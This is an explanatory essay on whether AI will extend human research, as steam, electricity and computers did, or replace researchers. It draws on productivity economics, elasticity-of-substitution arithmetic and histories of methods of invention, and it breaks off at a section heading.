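# Whether AI will extend human research, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, or replace the researchers

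## What are the two possibilities?

A general-purpose technology is one that most parts of an economy come to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these three criteria in 1995. Steam engines, electricity and the internet are the standard examples. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, so the term also covers ways of organising work and knowledge. Many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI) to the list. They disagree about whether people will keep making the inventions that draw out its value, as they did with steam and electricity, or AI systems will come to make those inventions themselves.

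Jovanovic and Rousseau, two economists who compared the electrical era with that of information technology, use "pervasiveness" to mean that a general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, and "improvement" to mean that it gets better over time and so keeps lowering costs. The third criterion is that the technology leads to further inventions. An electric motor is worth little to a factory laid out around a steam engine, and a computer is worth little to a bank that has no software for it, so somebody has to invent the new layout or the software. Each such invention makes the underlying technology more valuable, which gives its makers more reason to improve it, and the improvement makes more inventions worthwhile.

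People came up with the inventions that built on steam, electricity and computers, but the definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't require the inventors to be human. If AI spread to every sector, improved each year and led to many inventions in medicine and materials, it would meet all three criteria whether human researchers or AI systems had thought of those inventions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't settle whether it will extend human research or replace the researchers.

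### Extension and replacement

Researchers make new knowledge out of older knowledge. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler used positions of Mars that Tycho Brahe had recorded over many years to work out that the planet moves in an ellipse. Isaac Newton later showed that a single law of gravitation would produce Kepler's ellipses.

Under extension, AI makes researchers more productive, but research still needs people. Under replacement, AI systems carry out the whole cumulative research process, and human researchers are no longer needed. The difference would show if every human researcher in some field stopped work for ten years and left the computers and laboratories running. Under extension, new results would stop, perhaps immediately or perhaps after the machines had worked through the plans people left behind. Under replacement, new results would keep coming, and later ones would build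 on earlier ones.

Nobody is going to run that experiment, so observers need signs they can look for while people are still doing the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research, suggests several. They include how often people review or correct what AI systems do, the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship, and how much computing power companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI compared with those designed mainly by people. Another is whether researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work from them. Hiring figures are a weaker sign, because a company might sideline its researchers some time before it changed whom it hired or dismissed.

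The pace of progress is a poor guide to whether AI is extending human research or replacing the researchers. In the "expanding pie" model that Toner and colleagues describe, AI research may advance very rapidly while people stay central to it, because each round of automation turns up new work that AI systems cannot yet do. In their "fizzle" model, AI systems take over more and more of the research, but their capabilities still level off early. The size of AI's effect on research does not settle the question either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sees itself on a path where companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people keep control of the direction. That would transform research, but AI would still be extending human work rather than replacing the researchers.

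### One project, stage by stage

Take an imaginary laboratory that wants lithium-ion batteries to charge faster in cold weather.

Somebody has to choose that question over others, such as cost or fire safety, based on a sense of what matters and what is within reach. The next step is to form a hypothesis. Perhaps the liquid that carries ions between the electrodes thickens in the cold, and a different solvent might keep it thin. Testing this means mixing the liquid, building test cells, charging them several hundred times in a cold chamber and recording what happens. Somebody then has to check the result, since the new cells may have done better because that batch had better electrodes, and a second laboratory may fail to get the same result. Last, somebody decides whether to pursue this solvent, try its chemical relatives or drop the idea. That decision starts the next project and turns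 single results into cumulative knowledge.

If AI extends human research, it may still do much of this work. It might propose five hundred solvents, write the software that runs the cold chamber and spot the faulty batch, but at least one stage needs a person. People might keep the first and last stages, choosing the question and deciding what to build on, or they might keep the handling of chemicals or the checking. If AI replaces the researchers, AI systems do all five stages, and the decision at the end of one project starts the next without human involvement.

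The two possibilities differ in whether research needs human judgement or labour once somebody has stated the broad aim. People could still pay for an automated laboratory, ask it for better batteries and shut it down, but that would not mean they were doing the research, just as a ministry today does not do battery research by funding it.

By their own accounts, the leading AI companies have not replaced researchers even in their own field. OpenAI claims that its agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. These tasks correspond to the first and last stages of the battery project. The company's next target is an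 automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which would be replacement within AI research, and adds, "We are not there yet".

### Tasks, jobs and whole processes

Economists usually analyze automation by task, because a technology can take over a task without eliminating the job, or eliminate a job without taking over all the work the job was part of. Reports about automation often miss these distinctions. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives three examples. Computers and then spreadsheets took over accountants' calculations, and accountants turned to other work. Cash machines took over handing out cash, yet the number of bank tellers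 rose because branches became more profitable and banks opened more of them. Electric street lighting took over everything a lamplighter did, and the job disappeared, but people still designed the lamps, laid the cables and decided which streets to light.

A job can involve more tasks than its name suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use Karen Levy's example of truck drivers, who also inspect the vehicle twice a day, secure and sometimes unload the freight, make repairs, handle paperwork and talk to customers. A truck that drives itself on the motorway takes over only one of the driver's tasks, probably the easiest one to automate.

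Research divides in the same way. Toner and colleagues separate two roles in AI companies, though the roles overlap in practice. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running and fix bugs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. A company could automate every engineering task and still depend on its scientists. That would be extension, even if the engineers lost their jobs. Replacement requires automating the whole process, so a figure for how much code an AI system writes has to be combined with evidence about the other tasks.

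### Complements and substitutes

The effect of automating one task on the people who do the others depends on how the tasks fit together. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other. In Inference Magazine's example of cotton, machine weaving made handweaving less valuable because it was a substitute, and made printing designs on cloth more valuable because printing was a complement. But if the machine that packs the finished goods is already at capacity, cheaper weaving saves money without increasing the number of goods sold. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

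The elasticity of substitution measures this relation. It is the percentage by which a producer who wants to keep costs down will change the ratio of two inputs when one becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other. An elasticity of zero means the producer needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while an infinite elasticity means they are interchangeable. The dividing line is 1, below which a scarce input limits total output however plentiful the other becomes.

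A small example shows how much depends on it. Let a laboratory's output Y depend equally on analysis, A, and experiments, E, in the form economists commonly use:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Set A and E at 1, so that output is also 1. Now let AI multiply the amount of analysis while experiments stay where they were. (At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula turns into the square root of A times E.)

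| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the analysis | Output with 100 times the analysis | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no limit |
| infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in analysis adds 82 per cent to output, and the next tenfold increase adds little. No amount of analysis can more than double the laboratory's output. At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in analysis multiplies output by thirty.

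The row for 0.5, where the two tasks are strong complements, supports extension only as long as there is at least one essential task that AI cannot do. The elasticity in the table applies between two tasks, regardless of who performs them. If only people can run the experiments, they become the scarce input and their work gains in value. If AI systems can run experiments too, and run ten times as many, then both inputs rise tenfold and so does output, whatever the elasticity.

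Research may also be limited by something other than human labour. Inference Magazine argues that AI companies lack computing power for experiments more than they lack researchers. A shortage of computing power would slow research whether AI extends human research or replaces the researchers, and it would not make human researchers necessary.

### Where the positions divide

In both cases, AI would build on existing human knowledge. An AI system that replaced battery researchers would still start from the chemistry that people had already worked out, much as Newton started from Kepler. Showing that AI builds on existing knowledge is therefore no evidence for extension, because the dispute is over who does the new research. Extension and replacement could also happen at the same time in different fields. AI might carry out all the research in a field whose experiments run on computers, while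 a field that needs patients and hospitals still needs doctors. Extension could also last for years or decades before replacement, if replacement comes at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a normal technology, a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and that its economic effects will arrive over decades, as electricity's did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) argues that the research workforce will be automated, with the effective staff of each leading AI company growing within a year or two from thousands towards hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Others hold that the outcome is still open and that governments, companies and researchers can steer it.

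The first two positions conflict less directly than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor present their picture as the median outcome and decline to predict what would come after it. A workforce of several hundred thousand AI systems would still extend human research if people had to choose its questions and judge its answers.

A prominent text for the third position is a short statement that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released on 13 July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which had more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. It could then transform the economy more than the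 Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and could displace workers on a large scale as well as raise living standards, they think. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". They use "complements" in the economic sense, meaning that AI should make human work more valuable.

"Steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt", Korinek said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement, whereas AI may allow only a few years. He has a stake in the matter, since he is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead a research programme on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic (UVA Darden, 2026). The signatories also include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). The breadth of the list is weak evidence for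 any particular forecast. Axios attributed the wide agreement to tight and vague wording, and someone who expects AI to extend human research could sign as readily as someone who fears it will replace researchers.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers were being urged to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He wrote that he was glad none of them had tried to steer the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. But if policy ruined nuclear power, then policy can change the course of a major technology, which supports part of the signatories' case. The disagreement is over whether anyone knows enough to change it for the better. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed, thinks AI already has a direction. He sees the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that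 can do any work a person can, as in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, and he thinks leaving it alone would also be a choice.

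## How did steam, electricity and computers build on existing knowledge?

People who expect AI to extend human research often point to steam, electricity and computers. Each built on existing knowledge and took decades to raise productivity noticeably, while people developed the further inventions it needed.

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that the atmosphere presses hard on everything, and Denis Papin had made a small piston move by condensing steam under it. Historians are unsure how much of this Newcomen knew, but his engine worked on the same principle. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum.

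James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine when he noticed how much steam it wasted by heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke. In 1769 he patented a design that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. The design needed a cylinder bored accurately enough that the piston hardly leaked. John Wilkinson could supply one because he had invented a machine for boring cannon.

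Watt's engines ran at low pressure. Engines running at higher pressure used much less coal but needed boilers that could withstand it. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) describes how Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in the early nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was expensive enough to make them worthwhile. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so high pressure did not pay there until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Newcomen's engines had burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, Watt's 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2.

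Steam power spread slowly. In 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock and supplied no more power than its water wheels. Steamships took even longer to spread because they needed more fuel-efficient engines and cheap steel for lighter hulls. A steamer had to carry its own coal, which left little room for cargo on a long voyage. In 1870 the longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s steamers could reach the Far East at a profit.

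Crafts estimated what steam added to British productivity with growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources. A technology can raise output per worker because workers get more of the equipment, or because the equipment gets better or cheaper to run. For each technology he calculated:

contribution = (share of national income earned by the equipment × growth of equipment per worker) + (the technology's share of output × growth of its total factor productivity)

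Between 1850 and 1870, steam raised the growth of output per worker by 0.41 percentage points a year. Railways contributed 0.26 points, stationary engines 0.12 and steamships 0.03. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year, and multiplying this by railway profits' 2.1 per cent share of GDP gives 0.12 of the railways' 0.26 points. The other 0.14 came from growth in the railways' total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital used. It grew by 3.5 per cent a year, which is multiplied by 4 per cent because railway output equalled 4 per cent of GDP.

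Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. It had added only 0.01 percentage points a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, so it did little for productivity during the Industrial Revolution.

The estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that businesses got from steam without paying for them. These may have been large for the Corliss engine, whose better valves gave smoother power for less fuel. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that water power had tied factories to places with the right terrain and climate, and that the Corliss engine helped American manufacturers move into cities. Crafts thinks such gains mattered mostly after 1850, so counting them would strengthen his conclusion about timing. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, argued that people would have invested the same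 money in something else if the new technology had not existed, so only the improvement in efficiency should count. On that view, steam's peak contribution falls by about half, to 0.21 points.

### Why the improvements kept coming

Earlier societies had also produced important inventions, such as the windmill and the printing press, but growth had not continued for long afterwards. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, explains this in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Propositional knowledge is about how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge is about how to do something, such as casting iron or brewing beer. For most of history craftsmen knew that a technique worked but had little idea why. They could improve it by trial and error but could not tell which changes were worth trying, so improvement eventually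 stalled.

In Mokyr's account, the two kinds of knowledge began to contribute to each other in eighteenth-century Europe. Scientists took an interest in workshops, while cheap books, encyclopedias and learned societies made it easier for craftsmen to learn what scientists knew. Britain also had many skilled mechanics who could turn a drawing into a working machine.

Steam fits this account well. Knowledge about air pressure came before Newcomen's engine, and better engines later helped to produce a theory of heat that led to further improvements. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a given amount of heat could produce, and his answer became one of the foundations of thermodynamics. After 1850 the new theory explained why high pressure saved coal, and engineers then worked much harder on high-pressure engines, according to Crafts.

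People carried knowledge in both directions between theory and practice. Mokyr's account suggests that one clever machine would not have been enough, because sustained progress needed somebody to explain why a technique worked, somebody to build the next version, and an easy way for each to learn from the other. AI systems that replaced researchers would have to do all of this.

### Electricity

Science played a larger part in electricity from the start than it had in steam. Hans Christian Ørsted found in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle, and Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces a current. A steam engine or a water turbine usually turned the dynamo, a generator based on Faraday's discovery, so electrical engineers also built on older sources of power.

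Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but American factories took it up slowly. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), electric motors provided well under half of 1 per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s. Their share was roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and passed half only around 1920. David, an economic historian, had made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he presented it to economists puzzled that measured productivity hardly grew despite so many new technologies.

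The delay came from how steam-powered factories worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes these factories using engineering journals of the time. A single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

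Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This let them bring in power from a distant waterfall, but it changed nothing on the factory floor. It couldn't save much money either, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product. Even a better arrangement, with several motors each turning a short shaft, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, which saved less than 1 per cent of total cost. Until about 1910, many owners considered electric drive and chose steam, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

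That better arrangement, known as group drive, shows how the complementary inventions came about. In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids to bring it electric power from a nearby river. Two manufacturers offered large motors that would turn the mill's main shafts. S. B. Paine, a salesman at General Electric, proposed seventeen smaller motors instead, each driving its own group of machines. He planned to hang them from the ceiling to save floor space and use alternating current to avoid sparks in air full of lint. The mill's owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

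The next step, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment, so they could share a motor smaller than their combined peaks would require. Separate motors each had to handle their own machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could move materials through space that the belts had filled, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up tons of metal. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told fellow engineers that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

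The gain appeared in the national figures two decades later. In the figures Devine uses, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent between 1919 and 1929. Damron (2025) reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that earlier studies attribute only a quarter to a half of the 1920s growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity to electricity. Those studies relied on national totals, in which electrification coincided with many other changes. Damron compared individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the link, although the size of the national effect remains uncertain.

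### Computers

Computers drew on mathematical logic, on Alan Turing's 1936 description of a machine that could carry out any calculation, and on electronics. The transistor, which Bell Labs built in 1947, depended on the quantum theory of solids. Programmers then wrote operating systems, databases and spreadsheets, and managers had to work out how an airline or a supermarket should work once its records were on a computer.

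By the 1980s American companies had bought many computers, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David reports long-run estimates that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966 and by 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989.

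He thought computers were going through the same long transition as the dynamo. By his measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had at the start of the 20th century. Offices, like factories before them, had fitted the new machines into old arrangements. Many companies used personal computers as terminals for a central mainframe, which needed only a small fraction of the computers' capacity, much as factories had first used electric motors to turn the old shafts. Other firms used them to produce better-looking reports without changing how people worked together. In some offices, workers spent the time a computer saved them on learning the software and getting it to work.

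Productivity growth then picked up. The table compares the contributions of steam and computing, which includes software and telecommunications equipment. The steam figures are Crafts's for Britain, and the computing figures are estimates for the United States that he took from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology and period | More equipment per worker | Better or cheaper equipment | Total added to growth of output per worker (percentage points a year) |
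|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Computing, US, 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Computing, US, 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Computing, US, 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

When Solow made his remark, computing was already adding more to growth each year than steam had at its peak. The way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality explains part of the difference, but less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Crafts had already argued in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that computing's contribution before 1995 was relatively large. He came to think the real puzzle might be why people had expected so much of computing.

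This weakens the idea that computers added little to productivity for a long time. Productivity growth was poor in the 1970s and 1980s, but at least by this accounting, it would have been poorer without them.

The boom ended in the mid-2000s, when American productivity growth slowed again, and economists still disagree about why. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, describes the boom as petering out disappointingly early, after perhaps ten years. He warns against relying on electrification alone as a guide to AI, and gives equal weight to this early fading and to the long boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive. Steam contributed less each year than computing but did so for longer. The yearly contributions in the table add up to about 25 percentage points for steam over 80 years and about 27 for computing over 28 years. These sums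 are rough, since they compare two countries and two ways of measuring prices, but duration clearly matters as well as the peak rate.

### The J-curve, and where AI might be on it

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology can also seem to do nothing at first because the statistics miss much of the investment it requires. A company that installs new software also redesigns jobs, trains staff and works out new procedures. The results are assets because they will bring in money for years, but national accounts mostly leave them out.

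Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 95 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, although the five are building something of value. Two years later the redesign is finished, the five return to their old jobs, and the firm produces 110 units a year. Measured productivity jumps by almost 16 per cent, because the statistics include the extra output but never counted the work on the redesign as an investment. A graph of measured productivity dips before it rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

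Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity in 2017 would be almost 16 per cent above the official level if the measure included the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software.

Company surveys suggest that AI may be at the bottom of such a curve. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the dynamo as its model of a general-purpose technology and concludes that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, is one too. It also cites a 2025 McKinsey report in which 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that 37 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as before. Meanwhile, the share of firms with revenue above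 $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent in a year.

The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is fast compared with the electric motor, which supplied less than half of 1 per cent of factory power several years after Edison's first sales. The comparison overstates AI's lead, though, because a firm counts as a user if one department uses a chatbot, while the figure for motors measures the share of power they supplied.

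These numbers fit the J-curve, but they would look much the same if AI never did much for most firms. Until productivity rises, people can use the theory to explain away almost any disappointing result. Firms that have already finished reorganising would provide better evidence. If AI is following the same path as the dynamo, their productivity should be growing faster than that of similar firms that only bought the software.

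### If the technology could make its own complements

People made all the complementary inventions in these three histories, from the Lancashire boiler to the spreadsheet, because nothing else could. A steam engine could replace a water wheel or a horse, but it could not design a boiler, and an electric motor could not work out a better factory layout. These histories are therefore weak evidence that a technology that could invent would extend human research rather than replace the researchers.

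The delays need the same care, because they mix the time people spent inventing with the time they spent installing.

Steam was slow to spread mostly because engines good enough to justify switching had not yet been invented. On Crafts's figures, a horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870, so a mill owner who kept a water wheel in 1830 was often making a sensible choice. Crafts attributes the delay to the time it took to understand steam's potential when science and technology were still primitive. If somebody in 1800 had known what engineers knew in 1850, the delay might have been several decades shorter, though ironworkers would still have had to learn to make the boilers.

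With electricity, by contrast, roughly half of the delay between the first generating stations and the surge in productivity came after engineers had a good idea of what to do. Crocker was describing gains of 20 or 30 per cent in 1901, and by 1904 most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools. The surge came between 1919 and 1929, about 40 years after the first stations. The split is approximate because motors and power stations kept improving, but it fits what Damron found in North Carolina. Factories that ran on water power were less likely to electrify than those that ran on steam, probably because their owners had already spent money on dams and wheels. Factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by partnerships or individuals, who may have found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped,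 but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not reach much further.

If an AI system had given factory owners complete plans for unit drive in 1882, they would still have needed power lines and money for motors. The plans might have saved the first twenty years of the delay, but much less of the next twenty. The system could have shortened the remaining delay a little by designing cheaper motors, since owners replace old equipment sooner when the gain is larger. Offices face similar limits, because even a good plan for reorganising a bank only works if managers adopt it and staff change how they work. David's account of the personal computer suggests that firms start with the changes that least disrupt their organisation.

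This history shows how quickly a technology changes the economy, but research may change at a different speed. A laboratory that runs its experiments on computers has little old equipment to replace. AI systems could take over its research years before the average factory or bank had reorganised, so McKinsey's flat 37 per cent is poor evidence that researchers will not be replaced. Research that needs new buildings, clinical trials or rare equipment would still face the old delays.

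Electrification offers one good argument that AI will extend human research. The equipment makers of the 1890s sold motors by promising savings on coal. One of their engineers, whom Devine quotes, admitted that customers then discovered other savings that nobody had promised them. People on the factory floor, who could see which belts got in the way, found the most valuable use of the technology. To invent its own complements, an AI system would also need that kind of knowledge, and would have to get it from the people who do the work or by running the factory itself.

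## What happened when earlier inventions changed research itself?

Steam engines and electric motors took over work in mines and factories but left the work of inventing to people. Other inventions, known as methods of invention, make research more productive. Several have taken over tasks that researchers used to do by hand, which makes them closer precedents for AI than steam engines or electric motors.

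### From hybrid corn to deep learning

Baily and colleagues trace the phrase to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925, but Zvi Griliches made it famous among economists in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Plant breeders had found that corn became uniform but weak if they fertilised it with its own pollen for several generations, and that crossing two such inbred lines gave vigorous offspring. But the weak parents bore so little seed that farmers could not afford it. Breeders solved this with the double cross. They crossed line A with line B and line C with line D, then crossed the two vigorous offspring, which bore plenty of seed.

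Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could use the same method to develop corn for different regions. A hybrid bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the procedure with different lines for each one. Nearly all of Iowa's corn was hybrid by the early 1940s, when Alabama's farmers had hardly begun to plant it. Griliches attributed much of the gap to how soon seed companies and research stations had bred hybrids for each place. Breeders using the method still had to choose the lines, make the crosses and compare the results in the field.

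The microscope changed research in another way. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, point out that lenses were useful in spectacles but mattered more in microscopes and telescopes, which let people study things nobody had seen before. In the 1670s the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a homemade lens. His microscope created work for researchers without replacing any, since no one had been studying bacteria by a slower method. Some of that work came two centuries later, when Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and others established that such creatures cause disease.

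Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argue that deep learning is both a method of invention and a general-purpose technology. Deep learning trains a network with many layers of simple units by adjusting the connections between them until the network's predictions match known examples. The economists compare it with technologies that meet only one of the two descriptions, or neither:

| | Not a general-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |
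|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Software for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

Software for brain scans transformed the study of the brain but has little use in other fields, whereas deep learning could help wherever classification or prediction slows researchers down. The company Atomwise, for example, trained a neural network to predict which molecules would act on a biological target, so that chemists would have fewer to test. No drug found this way had reached the market when this example was published.

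Their evidence comes from 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015. They separated papers on learning systems, which include deep learning, from papers on robotics and on symbolic systems, in which programmers write the rules. Between 2004–06 and 2013–15, the number of papers on learning systems rose by 258 per cent in neuroscience, 133 per cent in biology and 123 per cent in medicine, but by only 18 per cent in computer science. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI publications were outside computer science. Patents offered weaker support, because inventors were still patenting more in robotics than in learning systems in 2014, and 71 per cent of the AI patents in the sample were for computer hardware and software.

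These counts are good evidence that deep learning was spreading, as a general-purpose technology does, but only weak evidence that it is a method of invention. A neuroscientist can publish a paper that uses a neural network even if the network didn't speed up any discovery.

Studies of company patents come closer to measuring what researchers produce. Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, followed 2,600 listed American companies from 2011 to 2021 and compared those that had installed AI products with those that had not yet. The adopters went on to obtain more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. They also spent more on research, employed more inventors and hired more people who had never patented before. Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, looked at patents outside information technology that cite an AI patent. These made up about 10 per cent of all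 patents outside information technology granted to American firms in the last two years of their data, which end in 2024. Firms with more of these AI-citing patents later grew faster in output and employment.

The studies' findings differ on total factor productivity. Acharya and colleagues estimate that adopters' productivity rose by almost 9 per cent relative to other firms, while Morse and Nain find no significant effect. The studies measure different things, since a firm can use AI without building on an AI patent. Firms also choose whether to do either, and better-run firms may have chosen AI more often, although both studies try to correct for this. Still, neither study suggests that firms were using AI to replace inventors.

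Most of these data predate generative AI. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a method of invention, like the microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth only until every workplace had them, but microscopes can keep raising it because they lower the cost of research. Researchers can use generative AI to fill in missing parts of images, analyse opinions in large bodies of text, draft papers and grant applications, and replace some laboratory work with simulations.

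Baily and colleagues' indicators for this are indirect. An index of American AI patents rose by about half after 2018, but it measures research on AI rather than research done with it. Scientists accounted for 6.4 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Claude models and only 0.9 per cent of employment, yet tasks clearly belonging to scientific discovery made up less than 1 per cent of requests. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they spoke to investors. These figures show interest and use, but they don't measure whether researchers discover more for the same effort. An early version of the paper cited such a measurement, from a 2024 study of materials scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but Baily and colleagues dropped it after his university and prominent researchers in the field questioned whether it was truthful.

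### When computers were people

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person. Astronomers and gunnery officers gave long calculations to teams who worked through them with pencils, printed tables and, later, desk calculators. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the American government set up in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, had about 450 human computers at its height. During the Second World War, the US Army employed women at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate the paths of shells. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate one path, while ENIAC, the electronic computer that the university's engineers finished in 1945, took 30 seconds.

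Human computing disappeared as an occupation over the next couple of decades. Six of the women in Pennsylvania became ENIAC's first programmers. At NASA's Langley laboratory, Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of human computers, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues. These are the famous cases and may not be typical.

Faster arithmetic opened up new research for the scientists who had ordered the calculations. In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published an attempt to forecast the weather by calculation. He had spent weeks working out six hours of change over part of Europe, and the answer was badly wrong. In 1950 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues used ENIAC to compute one-day forecasts, each of which took about a day. Within a few years, weather services were routinely issuing computed forecasts.

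The amount of calculation rose enormously, and so did the amount of science that depended on it. Charney succeeded where Richardson had failed partly because of ENIAC's speed, but also because he had chosen simpler equations that avoided Richardson's error, a choice ENIAC could not have made.

### More molecules, but not more drugs

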